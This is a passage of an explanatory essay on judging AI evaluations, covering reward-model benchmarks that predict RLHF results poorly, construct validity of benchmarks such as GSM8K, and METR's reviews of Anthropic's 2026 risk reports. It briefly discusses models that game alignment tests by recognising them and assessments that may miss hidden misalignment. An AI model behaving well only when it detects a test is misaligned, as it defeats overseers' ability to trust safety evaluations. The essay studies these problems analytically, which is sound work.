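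Some of the highest-scoring reward models did worse than this and often failed to improve the model they were training. They had started from a different model than the one being trained. Even a small difference could matter, as one mismatched pair was Tulu and Llama 3.1 Instruct, which descend from the same base model. Results also dropped when the reward model had learned from a different collection of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe behind a top reward model to their own model instead of downloading that reward model.

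One likely reason for the contrast is that best-of-N sampling, like the benchmark, has the reward model choose from a fixed set of answers. During RLHF, its scores change the answers that the language model writes next, so it soon has to judge answers unlike those it was tested on. Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. A reward model that gives a good answer 5.01 and a bad one 5.00 is as accurate as one that gives them 9 and 1, but it provides a much weaker signal for training. Malik and colleagues cite research by Razin and others, which found that training depends on the spread of a reward model's scores as well as on its accuracy.

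Comparing RewardBench 2 with other benchmarks would not have revealed that it predicts RLHF results poorly. Across the 17 reward models, its scores correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with four other sets of benchmark scores. The other benchmarks also predicted best-of-N results well and RLHF results poorly. Tests that agree closely can all fail to predict the outcome that matters.

Seventeen reward models is a small sample, and the language models involved are small and now old, so the pattern might differ for the much larger models that companies train today. The outcome was also an average of scores on nine other tests. Using it to validate RewardBench 2 assumes that those tests measure abilities people care about, and more of the same training can't test that assumption.

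### Why a quiet year proves little

For some evaluations, the outcome may never arrive. If an evaluator says that the risk of a catastrophe is low and no catastrophe follows, that is very weak evidence that the evaluator was right.

Suppose one evaluator puts the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1% a year and another puts it at 5%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99% if the first is right and 60% if the second is. Ten such years therefore favour the first evaluator by only 1.7 to 1. It would take about sixty years without a catastrophe to favour the first by 20 to 1, but AI companies replace their models within months.

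A risk assessment can be found to be wrong even if no disaster happens. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, mentions that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, replaced an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons with a worse one after it discovered that a filter had had a gap for eleven months. No catastrophe had shown that the earlier rating was too optimistic, but whether the filter worked was still a question of fact. When reviewers can't check a conclusion against an outcome, they can check the premises, the methods and whether the conclusion follows.

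### Does the test measure what its name promises?

Evaluators can check a method's construct validity, which is whether it measures the concept it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for things such as personality, which they can't observe directly. A language model's "reasoning" or "safety" can't be observed directly either.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to examine it. The questions below apply them to a test of mathematical reasoning.

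| Kind of validity | Question |
|---|---|
| Face | Does it look like a test of mathematical reasoning? |
| Content | Does it cover all the important parts of the subject? |
| Ecological | Do its problems resemble those people need to solve? |
| Predictive | Do its scores forecast how well a model will do later? |
| Convergent | Do its scores agree with those of other mathematics tests? |
| Discriminant | Do they agree less with scores on tests of other abilities? |

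The last two questions are best asked together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that tests of one ability should share a signal, and that the pattern of correlations should distinguish that ability from others. In the simplest statistical model, each test score is a hidden ability multiplied by a weight, plus a remainder specific to that test. If scores and abilities are on a standard scale, two tests of the same ability with weights of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.72.

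This is nearly the same arithmetic used to estimate three judges' accuracies from how often they agree, and it has the same weakness. The hidden ability might not be mathematics. If the two tests correlate at 0.72 with each other and 0.70 with a history test, they probably measure general ability, or perhaps just how many of the questions a model saw in training.

Bean and colleagues worked with 29 experts to review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that 78.2% of the articles defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the articles reported statistical tests or margins of error when comparing models, and 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity.

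These figures describe what researchers reported, not how valid their benchmarks are. A benchmark can measure something well even if its designers never defined it, and the evidence behind the 53.4% was sometimes weak. In some cases, the designers only suggested that their test captured what users wanted better than other tests did.

The experts also had to use their judgement. For 46 of the articles, a second expert answered the same questions, and the average kappa was 0.524. This version of kappa assumes that guessers pick every option equally often, so on a yes-or-no question, 0.524 would mean that the experts agreed 76% of the time. Most of the articles had only one main reviewer. The percentages are therefore a reasonable guide to the field but a poor basis for condemning any one benchmark.

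GSM8K is a widely used set of math word problems for schoolchildren, and its designers describe it as useful for probing a model's informal reasoning. Bean and colleagues point out that a model also needs to read well and do arithmetic to answer the problems. If it gets one wrong, the score doesn't show whether its reasoning, reading or arithmetic failed. The designers noticed the arithmetic problem and gave their own model a calculator, but a model that another team tests without one could score lower for that reason alone.

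High scores are ambiguous too, because a model may have remembered the answers instead of reasoning its way to them. Models did considerably worse on a new set of similar problems, probably because some of the original problems had leaked into their training data.

Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K to be generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics, but they are more cautious about treating it as a measure of logical reasoning. The same scores can support one claim and not another, so a reviewer has to ask what people will conclude from the benchmark. Their review ends with a checklist that covers this, though a benchmark could meet most of its items and still fail the one that matters for a particular claim.

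This problem is especially awkward for tests of whether an AI system is safe. Companies report results on benchmarks of alignment, which is roughly whether a model acts as its developers intend. But Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game these benchmarks. A well-meaning model would get the same score as one that behaves well because it recognises a test. With GSM8K, researchers could write new problems and see that scores fell. New tests may not help with a model that recognises tests, unless it mistakes them for ordinary use.

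### METR reviews a claim that risk is low

In a report published in August 2026, Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe because they were misaligned, meaning that they might act against their developers' intentions. It rated this risk as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks, published a review of that part of the August report.

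Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims. Broadly, it argues that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its precautions would probably stop much of any remaining harm. It also claims that Anthropic has thought of the right dangers.

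A reviewer can examine much of an argument like this even though nobody can observe the final answer. For example, Anthropic claims that unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour across the board is "very unlikely". It supports this with four lines of evidence, including its experience with earlier models and the results of its alignment tests. Each line alone is meant to show only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The combined conclusion is stronger than any one line supports, which is reasonable if the lines are largely independent.

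Some invented numbers show how much it matters whether lines of evidence are independent. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, and each line of evidence is three times as likely to turn up if the model is safe. Four independent lines would reduce the chance to about 0.3%. If all four rest on the same mistaken assumption, they count as one, and the chance is still about 8%. One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic lists among its limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

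In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

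When a reviewer accepts a conclusion but rejects much of the case for it, the disagreement still matters, because the reasons determine how long the conclusion will hold. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a more capable successor may not be safe, but if it is safe because its training gave it good aims, there is at least some hope that the same training will work next time. Anthropic and METR could therefore agree about the models of July 2026 and disagree about what to expect from the next ones.

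The more serious criticism is that the methods might not detect a higher risk. Suppose an assessment gives the verdict "low risk" to 95% of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones. If a model was thought equally likely to be safe or dangerous beforehand, that verdict raises the chance that it is safe to only 54%. If the assessment gave the same verdict to just 10% of dangerous models, the chance would rise to 90%. The verdict's value therefore depends on how the assessment performs on dangerous models, of which there are few or no known examples. Researchers could train some models to misbehave and see whether the assessment catches them, but a real case might be harder to detect than a deliberately created one.

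#### What METR could check

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could check whether the report's evidence supported its conclusions, but they would have had little chance of noticing if Anthropic had misread its own records. Anthropic had provided more material for the review of an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by its models, including drafts with and without redactions, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

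METR's review of another Anthropic report shows more clearly which points such a reviewer can settle. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. Part of the evidence was an internal survey about how people used the models. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that anyone with the responses could confirm. It also objected that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. These objections are matters of judgement, though METR could support them with its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

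METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. The absence of an outcome was useful evidence here because a model that could automate a whole field of research would probably have left visible signs within months. A year without a catastrophe is weaker evidence about the risk of one. METR still called the report's own evidence inadequate even though it agreed with the conclusion, since a conclusion can be correct when the argument for it is poor.

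#### What the public could not see

Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its August report. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version could have followed every step of the argument and still been too confident in the monitoring. Skill in judging arguments can't make up for missing evidence, especially when the organisation under review decides what to leave out.

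Anthropic also had the right to redact or veto METR's review. It did neither, but it sent comments. In response, METR made minor changes to wording, clarity and method, and kept its conclusions. This resembles the exchange of drafts that Scriven recommends. The right to veto still raises the funder's problem of unseen rejects, since the public wouldn't normally read a review that a company had blocked. It is somewhat reassuring that METR published such a critical review.

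Two more reviews followed in November, when METR had much greater access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Its companion, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for this second review, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers.

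METR was allowed to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redactions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR was very uncertain about how to combine it all. Readers can't tell whether they would have interpreted it the same way.

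Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. This seems right about standards. If METR calls one report adequate and another inadequate for reasons only METR and Anthropic can see, other companies can't learn what an adequate report would contain. But companies have legitimate secrets, and a reviewer who sees them and is allowed to describe what is missing is much better than no reviewer.

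Readers can't tell from one team's rating how much of it came from the team and how much from the evidence. They would learn this if two teams worked separately from the same confidential evidence and reached different ratings, and they wouldn't have to see the evidence themselves.
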